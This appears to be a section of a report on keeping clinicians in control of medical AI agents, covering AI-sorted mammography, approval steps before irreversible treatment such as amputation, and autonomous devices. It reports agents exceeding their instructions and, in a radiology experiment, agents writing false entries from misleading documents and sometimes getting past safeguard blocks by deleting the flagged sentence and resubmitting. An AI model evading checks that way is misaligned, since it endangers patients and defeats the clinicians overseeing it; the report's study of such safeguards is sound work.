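Irreversible treatments are especially hard to learn from. If surgeons amputate an infected foot, nobody finds out whether it would have healed, so the records can't show whether the decision was right. Such operations are also much rarer than routine scans. A hospital would do better to have a fixed rule that sends every irreversible decision to a person, and to use learned deferral only to pick out other cases for human review.

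### The AI sorts scans or acts as another reader

Of the arrangements in this section, the one tested in breast screening has the strongest evidence. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which mammograms needed two readers. A commercial program scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. Mammograms scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

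The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it.

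The 12% reduction in interval cancers described in news reports could easily be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups (0.88) ran from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it passed that test, but it has not been shown to prevent interval cancers.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% under double reading, and the false-positive rate was about the same. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% and that many Swedish regions have begun to use the method.

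Randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but the counts of detected cancers in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) add up to 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Radiologists using AI probably found many of the extra 65 earlier than they would have without it. Others may have been growths that would never have harmed the woman, in which case any surgery to remove them was unnecessary as well as irreversible. Further screening rounds should help show how many were of each kind.

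AI had a different role in other studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives results from national programmes in Denmark and Germany, but these come from ordinary practice, so differences between the women or the clinics may explain part of them.

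| Study | What the AI did | Cancers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose between one and two readers, and marked suspicious areas | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with double reading |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Replaced one of two readers | 1.04 times as many as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09) |
| Danish programme | Supported double reading | 8.2 per 1,000 screens, up from 7.0 |
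| PRAIM, Germany | Supported radiologists | 6.7 per 1,000 screens, against 5.7 without AI |

AI can also add a reading without replacing a radiologist's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another part of ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI couldn't remove a case from discussion.

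The main risk of sorting is that a woman whose cancer gets a low score loses her second human reader. The remaining radiologist may also search less carefully where the program has marked nothing, as readers did in the eye-tracking study described earlier. MASAI's overall results suggest that the benefits outweighed these risks for its radiologists, who were moderately to highly experienced, but less experienced ones might do worse.

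Screening suits AI partly because a positive result leads to more tests, so doctors can correct a false alarm before anyone operates, though a missed cancer is harder to correct. A hospital could sort irreversible treatments by risk, as the MASAI trial sorted scans, but the trial's safety results would not apply to those treatments. Every operation would need at least one human decision, and the riskiest would need two. Gommers told ecancer that the trial doesn't support replacing healthcare professionals, since at least one radiologist still has to read each scan.

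### A language model talks, and a fixed protocol decides

Another approach lets a language model talk with the patient but not choose the treatment. Clinicians approve rules in advance, and ordinary software applies them to what the patient reports. UpDoc, an American company, has developed such a product for adjusting doses of insulin, the hormone many people with diabetes inject to lower their blood sugar.

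A simple protocol might add two units of insulin after three high morning readings in a row, subtract four after any low reading, and call a nurse if a reading is dangerously low. The language model would ask the patient for her readings, record them and explain the new dose. It couldn't raise her dose by ten units, because no rule would allow it.

Reports conflict on whether American regulators have accepted generative AI in this role. One says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared UpDoc's product in December 2025, but trade press said in September 2026 that no marketed device used generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be true if the FDA cleared the dosing software and treated the language model as its interface, in which case the clearance wouldn't mean that the FDA trusted a language model to choose a dose.

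Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, make the general case for this design. They recommend a core of fixed clinical rules, because people can inspect them, control changes to them and expect the same answer every time. A language model would look for context that the rules miss, such as a worrying sentence in a recent message. Their paper is a conceptual framework and comes partly from a company in the field.

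Fixed rules don't protect a patient from wrong inputs. If she says she took 14 units last night and the language model records 40, the software will apply its rule to the wrong number. Vedadi and colleagues reported a 12.5% rate of invented or misremembered details for guardrailed AMIE, similar to the human interviewers' rates. A dosing system could reduce this risk by taking readings directly from the glucose meter and asking the patient to confirm her last dose.

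The language model also keeps one important clinical task, recognising when the protocol no longer applies. Suppose the patient has three high readings but mentions that she has been vomiting since yesterday. The rule would raise her insulin, although she may not be able to keep food down. The language model must pass her case to a nurse, because she has reported the vomiting only to it.

As with the anticoagulant renewal discussed earlier, the clinic can change an insulin dose tomorrow, but very low blood sugar tonight could kill the patient. A protocol suits insulin dosing because the dose can be changed in small steps, with frequent blood sugar readings. A protocol is unsuitable for deciding whether to amputate, because no rule written in advance could account for how much a particular patient values keeping his foot.

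### One AI supervises another

When an agent acts too often for people to check each step, a second AI can check it instead. ADVOCATE, the ARPA-H heart programme described earlier, is meant to include such a supervisor. People would then handle the cases it flags.

Google has built smaller versions of the idea. In guardrailed AMIE, a second agent checks each reply for medical advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites it up to three times if needed. Vedadi and colleagues added this agent because they thought an instruction to avoid advice wasn't enough, especially when a worried patient keeps asking. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* describes a newer system in which a "Planner" monitors the conversation and keeps a "Talker" within safe limits.

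The results are encouraging but don't show how much the supervision contributed. Guardrailed AMIE gave no individual medical advice in 90% of the simulated cases, close to the 91.7% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The co-clinician made one critical error across 98 written questions. In simulated video consultations, however, experienced doctors were better at spotting critical warning signs.

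A supervising AI also needs a clear standard to enforce. When three people labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations, they agreed only 80% of the time on whether a turn contained medical advice. A dose limit such as "never exceed 40 units" would be much easier to enforce than "don't give advice" or "don't take unreasonable risks".

The two AIs may also make the same mistakes, like the models described earlier that misjudged the same patients. Suppose an agent makes 200 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and its supervisor normally catches 70% of mistakes, leaving 60. If half of the 200 come from a misunderstanding that both systems share, and the supervisor catches only 10% of those, 120 remain. Giving the supervisor information that the agent didn't use could reduce the number of shared mistakes.

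A supervising AI is most useful if it can stop an irreversible action but can't approve one. Its mistakes then cause delays instead of wrong operations. A surgeon would still decide whether to amputate, but the AI could stop the preparations if the consent form named the other foot. This rule would need exceptions where a delay is dangerous, as with a stroke.

### Authority widens as evidence accumulates

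Under staged autonomy, an agent starts with little authority and gains more as its record improves. Zhu and colleagues drew on similar scales for self-driving cars and surgical robots when defining their own levels. Zabolotnii and colleagues propose three stages for clinical AI, none of them fully autonomous. At first, the system only monitors and raises alerts. If it proves reliable, it may make recommendations, all of which a human reviews. If there is convincing evidence that it is safe, it may act directly in a few defined situations under continued supervision.

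Utah's prescribing pilots, described in a later section, also move through phases. Phases let a hospital learn about an agent while its mistakes are still easy to correct, but it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough to move to the next one.

An agent with no failures in *n* independent cases could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. The Boston study had no safety stops in 100 chats, so the true rate could be as high as 3%. To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases fail, a hospital would need about 3,000 cases without a failure. At 500 irreversible proposals a month, as in the earlier example, that would take six months, plus however long the harm takes to appear.

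The record must also show how well the agent performs without human correction. While a human reviews every recommendation, few patients may come to harm even if the agent is often wrong. A hospital that counted only harmed patients could give more autonomy to an agent whose mistakes the reviewer had been catching. It should base the record on what the agent proposed before anyone changed it, and have someone other than the usual reviewer judge a sample of those proposals.

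Software updates create another problem. Halfway through the Boston study, the team replaced AMIE's underlying model with a faster one because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality, and a doctor was watching every chat. But the change meant that each model completed only about 50 chats, too few to rule out a failure rate of 6% by the same calculation. An agent that has qualified to act alone should have to requalify after such a change, at least on a smaller set of tests.

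Success at one task is weak evidence of competence at another. Safely renewing 10,000 blood pressure prescriptions shows very little about whether an agent can make decisions about amputations. Even a long record of correct predictions about infected feet wouldn't show that the agent should decide whether to amputate, because the patient's values would still matter. Staged autonomy therefore suits reversible tasks with quick, clear results. For irreversible tasks, a hospital could let the agent advance only as far as preparing the decision.

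### What each arrangement leaves to the human

The table compares the arrangements in their usual forms.

| Arrangement | What the human still does | What can happen without a human decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent takes the history | Decides on diagnosis and treatment | The agent leaves out a question |
| Separate roles | Handles the assigned stages or cases | The AI completes a stage, or a whole case |
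| Learned deferral | Decides the cases the system hands over | The AI decides all the others |
| Sorting, as in MASAI | Reads every scan at least once | A scan loses its second reader |
| Fixed protocol | Approves the rules and handles exceptions | The software changes a dose within the rules |
| AI supervisor | Handles the cases the supervisor raises | The agent does anything the supervisor accepts |
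| Staged autonomy | Reviews everything at first, then supervises | At the last stage, the agent acts within set limits |

Only the history-taking arrangement and MASAI's version of sorting require a human decision in every case. MASAI also has by far the best evidence, a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women, but the trial tested the reading of scans, not treatment. Guardrailed AMIE has been tested in a randomised simulation, and a related version in a small clinic study. The case for using the other arrangements to control irreversible treatment rests mostly on argument.

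In several of the proposed arrangements, an important part of the human's authority moves to whoever sets the score at which a case goes to a doctor. If a manager raises that score, some patients' cases will no longer reach a doctor, even though no clinician decided this. A hospital should therefore treat such a change as a clinical decision and record who made it.

Hospitals can also combine these arrangements. For the man with the infected foot, one agent could take his history and collect his test results, and a second AI could block the operation if the records conflicted. A fixed rule would send every proposed amputation to a surgeon, however confident either system was, and the surgeon would talk to the man before deciding.

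## How can human approval be built in before a step that cannot be undone?

An approval step protects a patient only if the agent can't bypass it and a refusal can still change what happens. A hospital therefore has to decide which actions need approval, stop the agent from taking them without it, and ask the right person early enough. Surgeons and nurses have for years paused for a similar check before the first cut, but they often skip parts of it.

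### Sorting the agent's actions

A hospital can start by listing everything the agent could do and sorting the list by what each action does to the patient.

| Class | Example for a man with an infected foot | What the agent may do alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read | Look up his blood results and old scans | Open what the task requires |
| Draft | Write a referral or propose an antibiotic | Write it and mark it as a draft |
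| Reversible act | Book or move a clinic visit | Act within set limits and tell a named person |
| Irreversible act | Confirm an amputation, or tell him that he will lose the foot | Nothing until a human agrees |

An order also belongs in the last class if staff will carry it out without asking further questions, even though software rarely performs the irreversible act itself (a surgeon, for example, does the cutting).

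*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which gives general advice to software developers, classes sending an email as a recoverable action, one that an agent may take as long as it notifies the user. That works for a meeting invitation but not for an email telling a woman that she carries the gene for Huntington's disease. A developer sees only that both are emails, so clinicians need to decide which actions are recoverable.

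The type of command is also too crude a guide to whether a step can be undone. Canvas Medical's Hyperscribe, which turns recorded consultations into chart entries, can use only predefined commands, according to *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). One of them, "Prescribe", creates a medication order. The order could be for a daily tablet that the patient can stop taking tomorrow or for an injection that lasts a month, so the approval rule has to depend on what the order contains.

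Reading and drafting can also do harm. An agent may open private records it doesn't need, and nobody will notice if they never appear in its answer. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026) examines this problem. A draft has the effect of a final document once other staff rely on it. One person interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues expected "terrible mistakes" if AI wrote patients' histories straight into permanent records without review.

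*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a sensible default in which the software blocks forbidden actions, allows those on a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a human. No list will cover every action, but under this default, any that nobody thought to classify reach a person instead of going ahead.

### Withholding the permission

Agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so a hospital needs controls that work even when an agent disobeys. Safin and Balta describe two, besides withholding a tool from the agent. The hospital can restrict what a tool accepts, so that a booking tool takes clinic visits but rejects operating theatre slots. Or it can let the agent write only to a provisional record, which has no effect until a human commits it.

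Hospitals already have the technology for much of this. SMART on FHIR, a common standard for connecting software to health records, lets a hospital grant access to particular kinds of data for particular patients. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for leaders of academic hospitals, notes that many vendors ask for broad access because it simplifies installation, and advises hospitals to negotiate for the minimum.

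*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the ordering system requires an agent to collect signed confirmations from independent sources before prescribing a controlled drug. These sources include a drug-interaction database and a register of prescribing licences. Each confirmation applies only to that request and expires. A hospital could treat an amputation the same way, releasing the theatre booking only after the surgeon and the patient had both signed for the specific operation on the specific foot, so that the agent couldn't reuse consent given a month earlier for removing a toe.

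A signature proves who vouched for something, but not that it is true. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested the limits of technical safeguards. They wrote 48 fictional cases in which an agent had to complete radiology paperwork, such as a summary for a cancer team. For 43 of them, they made a second version with a misleading outside document, for example a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Six current agents worked through every version.

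With only the usual access permissions, the agents made at least one seriously false or unsupported entry in 19.4% of runs. Adding fixed rules, such as checking that a cited report exists and is current, lowered this rate to 16.7%. Adding a second language model to check each entry lowered it further, to 13.2%. Together, the two safeguards cut the rate by about a third, or 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5).

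The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the runs that contained one, and 58% of the seriously wrong statements they wrote in those runs cited it as their source. Safeguards rightly blocked something in 170 runs, but a serious error still got through in 41 of them, sometimes because the agent deleted the sentence that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest.

These were invented cases in German, so the percentages don't predict error rates in a hospital. But the cases show why it isn't enough to deny an agent permission to book an operation. The agent can still write "left" for "right" in the document the surgeon will read.

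### Where the approval step belongs

Approval has to come while the decision can still be changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* makes this point about agents in general, contrasting oversight before an irreversible action with a nominal review at the end. In an amputation, some options close before the incision. Once under anaesthesia, the patient can no longer object. And if the agent has already told him that his foot can't be saved, that will affect how he hears everything the surgeon says afterwards. Dinc and Ardic would therefore require a clinician's approval before any treatment recommendation reaches a patient.

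An approval can also come too early. If an agent bases its proposal on a copy of the record made at noon and a surgeon approves it at one, her decision can't take into account a blood test that comes back at two. Her approval should lapse after a set time, or as soon as a relevant new result arrives.

Safin and Balta distinguish escalation from fixed checkpoints, which stop the agent every time. In one of their examples, an agent sorted incoming documents for a public body and emailed them to the right department. At first, staff approved every email. As accuracy improved, the designers dropped that checkpoint and sent people only the items with low confidence scores. This was reasonable because the recipient of a misdirected document can send it back. An amputation cannot be undone, so the checkpoint before it should stay however accurate the agent becomes.

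### Who approves, and what they need to see

The rule should name a person who is competent to make the decision and has the power to refuse it, as well as a deputy. For an amputation, that means the surgeon accountable for the operation, along with the patient. Naming "the care team" isn't enough, because each member can assume that another has checked.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends showing the approver what the agent wants to do, why, what will change and how to undo it. For an irreversible act the last item has no answer, and the screen should instead list the options that the patient will lose. For the infected foot, the surgeon would need:

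- the latest photograph and test results themselves, with dates, as well as the agent's summary of them
- the alternatives, including waiting and removing only part of the foot
- whatever is missing, such as a test of blood flow
- any sources that contradict each other
- what the agent has already done, including whom it has told and what it has booked or cancelled

The last item matters because refusing the operation won't restart the man's blood thinner if the agent has already stopped it to prepare for surgery. The surgeon needs to know that if she refuses, she still has to decide what to do about the blood thinner.

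The Guide also recommends presenting several approvals together. This saves time when an agent wants to change five files, but batching makes it easy to sign without reading, as Cigna's doctors did, so irreversible decisions should be presented one at a time. *ClinGuard* (2026) points out that human review often leaves no structured explanation, so the approver should also write a sentence giving her reason.

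### When nobody answers

The Guide lists three options if an approver doesn't respond: remind them, go ahead with a safe default, or stop. Silence should never count as agreement to an irreversible act. But stopping can be just as harmful, because an infection keeps spreading while a request sits unread.

The agent should therefore keep reversible care going and pass the request to the next person in time for them to act. A hospital can set the timing by working backwards from the deadline. Suppose an operation has to start by six in the evening, preparation takes an hour, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. Someone must then open the request by 4.40. If the hospital gives each of three people 30 minutes to answer before calling the next, the first request has to go out by 3.10. If the agent waits until five to ask, the surgeon has no real choice because there is no time left for a review.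 The next section deals with emergencies that leave no time for this chain of requests.

### Logs and the power to stop

A useful log lets someone reconstruct the decision later. It should show which records the agent opened and why, what it proposed, which software version it was running, what the approver saw and what she changed. The hospital should also keep rejected proposals, since they show what the agent would have done without an approver.

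Staff also need a way to stop the agent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* recommends deciding in advance what makes the system pause automatically, who may pause and restart it, how work continues during a pause, and how often staff test the stop switch. A test might show, for example, that the backup plan relies on someone who doesn't work at weekends.

Staff shouldn't have to halt the whole service over one patient, as the observer in the warfarin clinic had to. Any nurse should be able to stop the agent for one patient without giving a reason first, but only a senior clinician should be able to restart it. Stopping the agent halfway through a task can be dangerous, so whoever takes over needs a list of what it has started and not finished.

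### Catching chains of small steps

Approving each action separately doesn't prevent gradual losses like that of the woman recovering from a fall. An agent might likewise move the man's blood-flow test from Monday to Thursday because the clinic is full, then to the following week because he has no transport, until it is too late to save the foot.

Mistakes are harder to catch early when agents act on each other's output. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes a chain in which a diagnostic agent passes its conclusion to a scheduling agent, which triggers a third agent to request the insurer's approval. Each agent treats what it receives as correct, so an early mistake can reach several systems before a person sees it.

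A clinic can set limits on the whole course of care. It could let the agent postpone the test once, then require a nurse to agree to any further delay. It could also set a deadline for the test that applies regardless of who postponed it or why. Someone should also check every few days which of the patient's original options remain.

### What surgery has learned from pausing

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008 (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, 2024). The checklist has a sign-in before anaesthesia, a time-out before the incision and a sign-out at the end. At the sign-in, two professionals independently confirm the patient's name, the site, the procedure and the consent form, according to *The surgical time-out*.

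The evidence that surgical safety checklists save lives is mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared eight hospitals around the world before and after they adopted the checklist, and found that the death rate fell by nearly half. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell, but the trial didn't show a clear reduction in deaths. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario and found no significant reduction in deaths or complications.

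One likely reason for the difference is that hospitals can adopt a checklist without staff carrying it out properly. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, observers watched 854 operations at ten hospitals. Staff went through the items due before anaesthesia for fewer than half of the patients. Two hospitals covered at least some of these items more than 90% of the time, while three completed them 5% of the time or less.

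Staff also tend to complete the easy checklist items and skip the awkward ones. In *Evaluating Surgical Safety and Quality Assurance by Conducting an Audit*, staff confirmed identity, procedure and consent in all 200 operations but marked the surgical site in only 84. *Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* reports a similar pattern in China, where teams completed three items on the health ministry's version of the checklist over 97% of the time but discussed the patient's recovery and any concerns in only 28% of cases.

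*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, a video study of 45 gynaecological operations, found that the sign-in was rarely structured, with people coming and going while they prepared their own equipment. The time-out went better, but nobody repeated the checks when someone new joined the team partway through.

Adherence can be much higher. In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, Swiss teams read the whole list aloud in 87% of 72 observed time-outs. Being watched may have raised that figure, since staff openly acknowledged the observers in about a fifth of all the situations studied.

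American hospitals still reported 127 operations in 2024 that were the wrong procedure or were done on the wrong person or the wrong part of the body, and 36% of them caused permanent harm, according to *Patient falls, wrong surgeries, care delays lead rise in sentinel events* (Danford, 2025). Missing or incomplete time-outs before surgery were among the leading contributors (AORN, *make all surgeries the right ones*). Reporting is mostly voluntary, so the count can't show how common such mistakes are.

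Surgeons could easily come to treat an agent's approval screen as another set of boxes to tick. Approving by reflex would be harder if the surgeon had to enter something that only a person who had examined the patient would know, such as how far the redness on the patient's skin extended that morning. When another surgeon takes over, the software should require a new approval.

A second clinician helps only if she forms her own view. If two people each catch 70% of errors and work independently, they miss 9%. If the second agrees with the first, they miss 30%, the same as one person. The second clinician should therefore examine the foot before she sees her colleague's opinion or the agent's.

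Medicine also uses waiting periods. Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, generally pays for a sterilisation only if at least 30 days have passed since the patient consented. The government introduced the rule in the 1970s after doctors sterilised poor women without proper consent. The wait gives a patient time to escape pressure. But a woman who is sure of her decision and signs late in pregnancy may give birth before the 30 days are up and miss her chance to have the operation during the same hospital stay.

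Software could enforce a waiting period without exception, which would also make a badly chosen one harder to bypass. A fixed delay would be dangerous for a patient with an infected foot. The wait should instead last only until a particular test result arrives, and the surgeon and patient should agree beforehand what would end it early.

### The infected foot, step by step

Here is how these rules might fit together for the man with diabetes. The clinic is imaginary.

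| Step | What the agent may do | Who decides | What goes in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First alert | Compare his photograph with last week's, alert the clinic and hold a same-day visit | A nurse decides how soon to see him | The photograph, the time of the alert and her reply |
| Assessment | Collect results and list missing tests | A doctor examines the foot and orders tests | Her findings, entered before she opens the agent's summary |
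| First treatment | Draft an antibiotic order and check for allergies | The doctor prescribes | The draft, her changes and a review date |
| Choosing what to offer | Set out the evidence for each option on the clinic's standard list | The surgeon, after a second clinician has examined the foot | Both opinions and the reasons for them |
| Consent | Arrange an interpreter and send information the surgeon has approved | The patient, after talking to the surgeon | The options they discussed, his questions and his choice |
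| Booking | Hold a provisional theatre slot | The surgeon confirms it | Which foot, how much of it, and when her approval lapses |
| In theatre | Halt the preparations if records conflict | The patient confirms the foot while awake, and the team confirms again before the incision | Who took part, and how they settled any conflict |

Suppose on Monday the agent notices the redness has spread, and a nurse sees the man that afternoon. On Tuesday he and the surgeon agree to wait a week for the test that will show whether the foot can heal. They also agree to end the wait if he develops a fever or the redness spreads past a line the surgeon draws on his skin. The agent may check his photographs daily and call the surgeon, but it can't change these conditions.

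On Thursday the redness crosses the line. The agent alerts the surgeon, who is operating and doesn't answer, so after 30 minutes it calls her deputy. He examines the foot, explains that waiting has become more dangerous and talks through the options again. The man chooses amputation. The deputy then confirms the theatre slot that the agent has held since the morning.

An hour later the blood-flow result arrives, and the deputy's approval lapses automatically because the result could show that surgeons can save the foot by reopening an artery. The deputy reads the result and sees that it does not show this, so he tells the man and approves the operation again.

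On Friday, as the team gathers, the agent finds an old letter from another hospital that mentions an infection in the right foot. All the other records refer to the left foot, so the agent halts the preparations. A nurse checks the mark on the left foot and asks the man, who is still awake. The surgeon finds that the letter is about an infection from three years ago, records this and clears the halt. The agent couldn't have cleared it, even if it was sure the letter was out of date.

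### Delay and fatigue

Approval steps take time, and people who see too many stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* calls this approval fatigue. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, write that software can increase clinicians' workload if they still have to interpret its output, choose the next step and carry it out by hand.

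In the experiment by Eminovic and colleagues, the software with both safeguards on blocked 595 actions in 546 runs, and 68% of those blocks were unnecessary. If each block had gone to a clinician, she would have been interrupted about once per task, usually unnecessarily. Instead, the agents received the reason for each block and could revise their work, and the extra safeguards didn't detectably reduce how often they completed tasks correctly. A hospital could also let agents try to resolve blocks first and show people only the conflicts that remain.

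The agent can avoid much of the delay from the surgeon's review by collecting results and holding a theatre slot while she is still deciding. But a booked theatre and a waiting team make it harder for her to say no, so provisional bookings should be easy to cancel.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also suggests considering automation for actions that users always approve. This is sensible for reversible actions, but for irreversible ones it could remove the approval step because a surgeon approved every proposal without reading it.

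### Deciding the outcome before anyone approves

A harder objection is that the agent may have determined the decision before the approval step, because it chooses which facts to put first and how to describe the odds. "The foot has an even chance of healing" and "there is a 50% risk that he will need a later, riskier operation" could describe the same patient, but the second makes amputation today sound prudent. If the agent doesn't mention that surgeons might reopen the artery, the approver may never consider it.

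Clinicians, rather than the agent, can write the list of options in advance for each kind of irreversible decision, always including waiting, and set the wording used to describe the risks. The hospital can also compare what patients choose when the agent presents the options in a different order. If the order changes how many patients choose to have a foot amputated, the way the agent presents the options is partly determining the decision.

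These measures help only patients whose cases reach a surgeon. If the agent had judged Monday's photograph normal, nobody would have seen the man that day and there would have been nothing to approve. The clinic therefore also needs a nurse to regularly check a sample of the photographs the agent didn't flag.

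## Who decides when there is no time to ask?

Calling one doctor after another, as the agent did for the man with the infected foot, takes minutes, and some patients can't wait that long. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. The patient faints within seconds, and brain damage begins within minutes. Nobody could read and approve a proposal in that time, so a rule requiring approval would prevent treatment. People can still control what happens if they decide in advance.

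People can decide in advance through standing authorisation, which is permission for a machine to act whenever stated conditions are met. Hospitals have long given similar permission to staff, for example by letting nurses inject adrenaline at the first signs of a severe allergic reaction. But whoever sets a machine's conditions has to think of the exceptions beforehand, because the machine applies only what is in its program, whereas a nurse can notice that something about a patient makes the order wrong.

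### The implanted defibrillator

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous rhythm. A cardiologist chooses the settings, and the patient accepts the implant knowing that it will act without asking. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes a trial of 1,500 patients that compared several settings. One group's devices began treatment 2.5 seconds after the heart rate reached 200 beats a minute. Another group's waited 12 seconds at 200 to 249 beats a minute and 60 seconds at 170 to 199, because many fast rhythms stop without treatment.

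Sometimes the device shocks a patient who doesn't need it, usually because it mistakes a fast but less dangerous rhythm for a deadly one. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy* (Frodi, Diederichsen and colleagues, 2024) followed 2,998 patients who received a defibrillator at a Copenhagen hospital. Over a median of 4.3 years, 12.1% had at least one appropriate shock and 2.7% had at least one inappropriate shock. The rate of first inappropriate shocks was 0.49 per 100 patients per year. A shock is "appropriate" if the device identified the rhythm correctly. Not every appropriate shock saves a life, because some of those rhythms would have stopped anyway.

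Other studies have found much higher rates. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* cites a pooled rate of 6.4% a year from 16 trials published between 2002 and 2015, and 1.9% in a study that used better detection and settings. In *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, 22% of patients had inappropriate shocks, though these became much rarer after doctors raised the heart rate that triggers treatment and lengthened the wait before it. A newer type of defibrillator, with its wire outside the blood vessels, gave inappropriate shocks to 9.8% of patients within a year, according to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*. A patient therefore needs the rate for their own kind of device and settings.

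Raising the heart rate that triggers a shock can prevent inappropriate shocks, but it can also miss appropriate ones. *Relation between detection rate and inappropriate shocks* analysed a trial in which 7.6% of patients whose devices used a simple detection method had an inappropriate shock at a heart rate of 170 or more, and 4.5% had one at 200 or more. A trigger of 200 would have spared about 3% of these patients an inappropriate shock, but about 1.7% would have missed an appropriate one, although that difference could be due to chance. With a more sophisticated detection method, only 3.9% of patients had an inappropriate shock even at the lower trigger, which made the choice easier.

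The cardiologist who picks 170 or 200 is therefore making part of a decision that may take effect years later. The manufacturer makes that part if she keeps the factory settings.

The patient can't stop an individual shock but can withdraw permission for shocks. A clinician can switch them off from outside the body, and a magnet held over most models suspends them while it stays in place. Some people near death ask to have the shocks switched off, because a failing heart can set off repeated, painful ones. Doctors generally treat the request like any other refusal of treatment.

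Standing authorisation is easy to defend here because failing to act is usually worse than acting wrongly, whereas the reverse was true for the amputation. Inappropriate shocks are frightening and painful. *New Diseases Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices (CIEDs)* cites a trial in which patients who received such shocks were twice as likely to die, although the heart problems that set off the shocks may explain part of the increase. Untreated ventricular fibrillation, however, is almost always fatal.

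### Automated insulin delivery

An automated insulin system connects a glucose sensor to a pump, and software adjusts the insulin flow every few minutes. The patient and a clinician agree on the settings, and with most systems the patient still enters meals. The patient's permission covers hundreds of small adjustments a day, unlike permission for a defibrillator, which covers a rare, powerful shock.

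The pump's errors also develop more slowly. Nobody can take insulin back out of the body, but if the sensor shows that blood sugar is falling, an alarm gives the wearer time to stop the pump and eat something sweet. While awake, the wearer is on the loop and can intervene in time. A wearer who sleeps through the alarm depends on the software's limits, such as a maximum dose and an automatic pause when blood sugar is low. Those limits should be strict enough to protect someone who doesn't respond.

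### How much do surgical robots do alone?

In 2017 Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for surgical robots, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classifies 49 robots cleared for use in the United States on a similar scale without level 0.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
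| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the patient and carries it out after the surgeon approves it | 3 |
| 4. High autonomy | Plans, operates and adjusts the plan while a surgeon oversees it | 0 |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without a human | 0 |

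One of the level 3 robots shapes bone for knee and hip replacements while the surgeon watches, and another harvests hair follicles for transplants. A surgeon could use a level 1 robot for a far more dangerous operation than either, so a robot's level is a poor guide to how badly a patient could be harmed.

A headline that calls surgery "autonomous" may mean only that a machine carried out a surgeon's plan. In August 2026 the Russian state outlet Sputnik announced the country's first autonomous hip replacements, in two patients. Sputnik's *Surgical Robot Performs Russia’s First Autonomous Hip Replacement Surgery* (2026) quotes a Moscow official as saying that the surgeons monitored every stage and made all the clinical decisions.

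### The gallbladder experiment

An experiment led from Johns Hopkins University went further, but on dead tissue. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot on eight pig gallbladders outside the body. Clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body takes 17 steps, and the robot completed all of them on all eight gallbladders.

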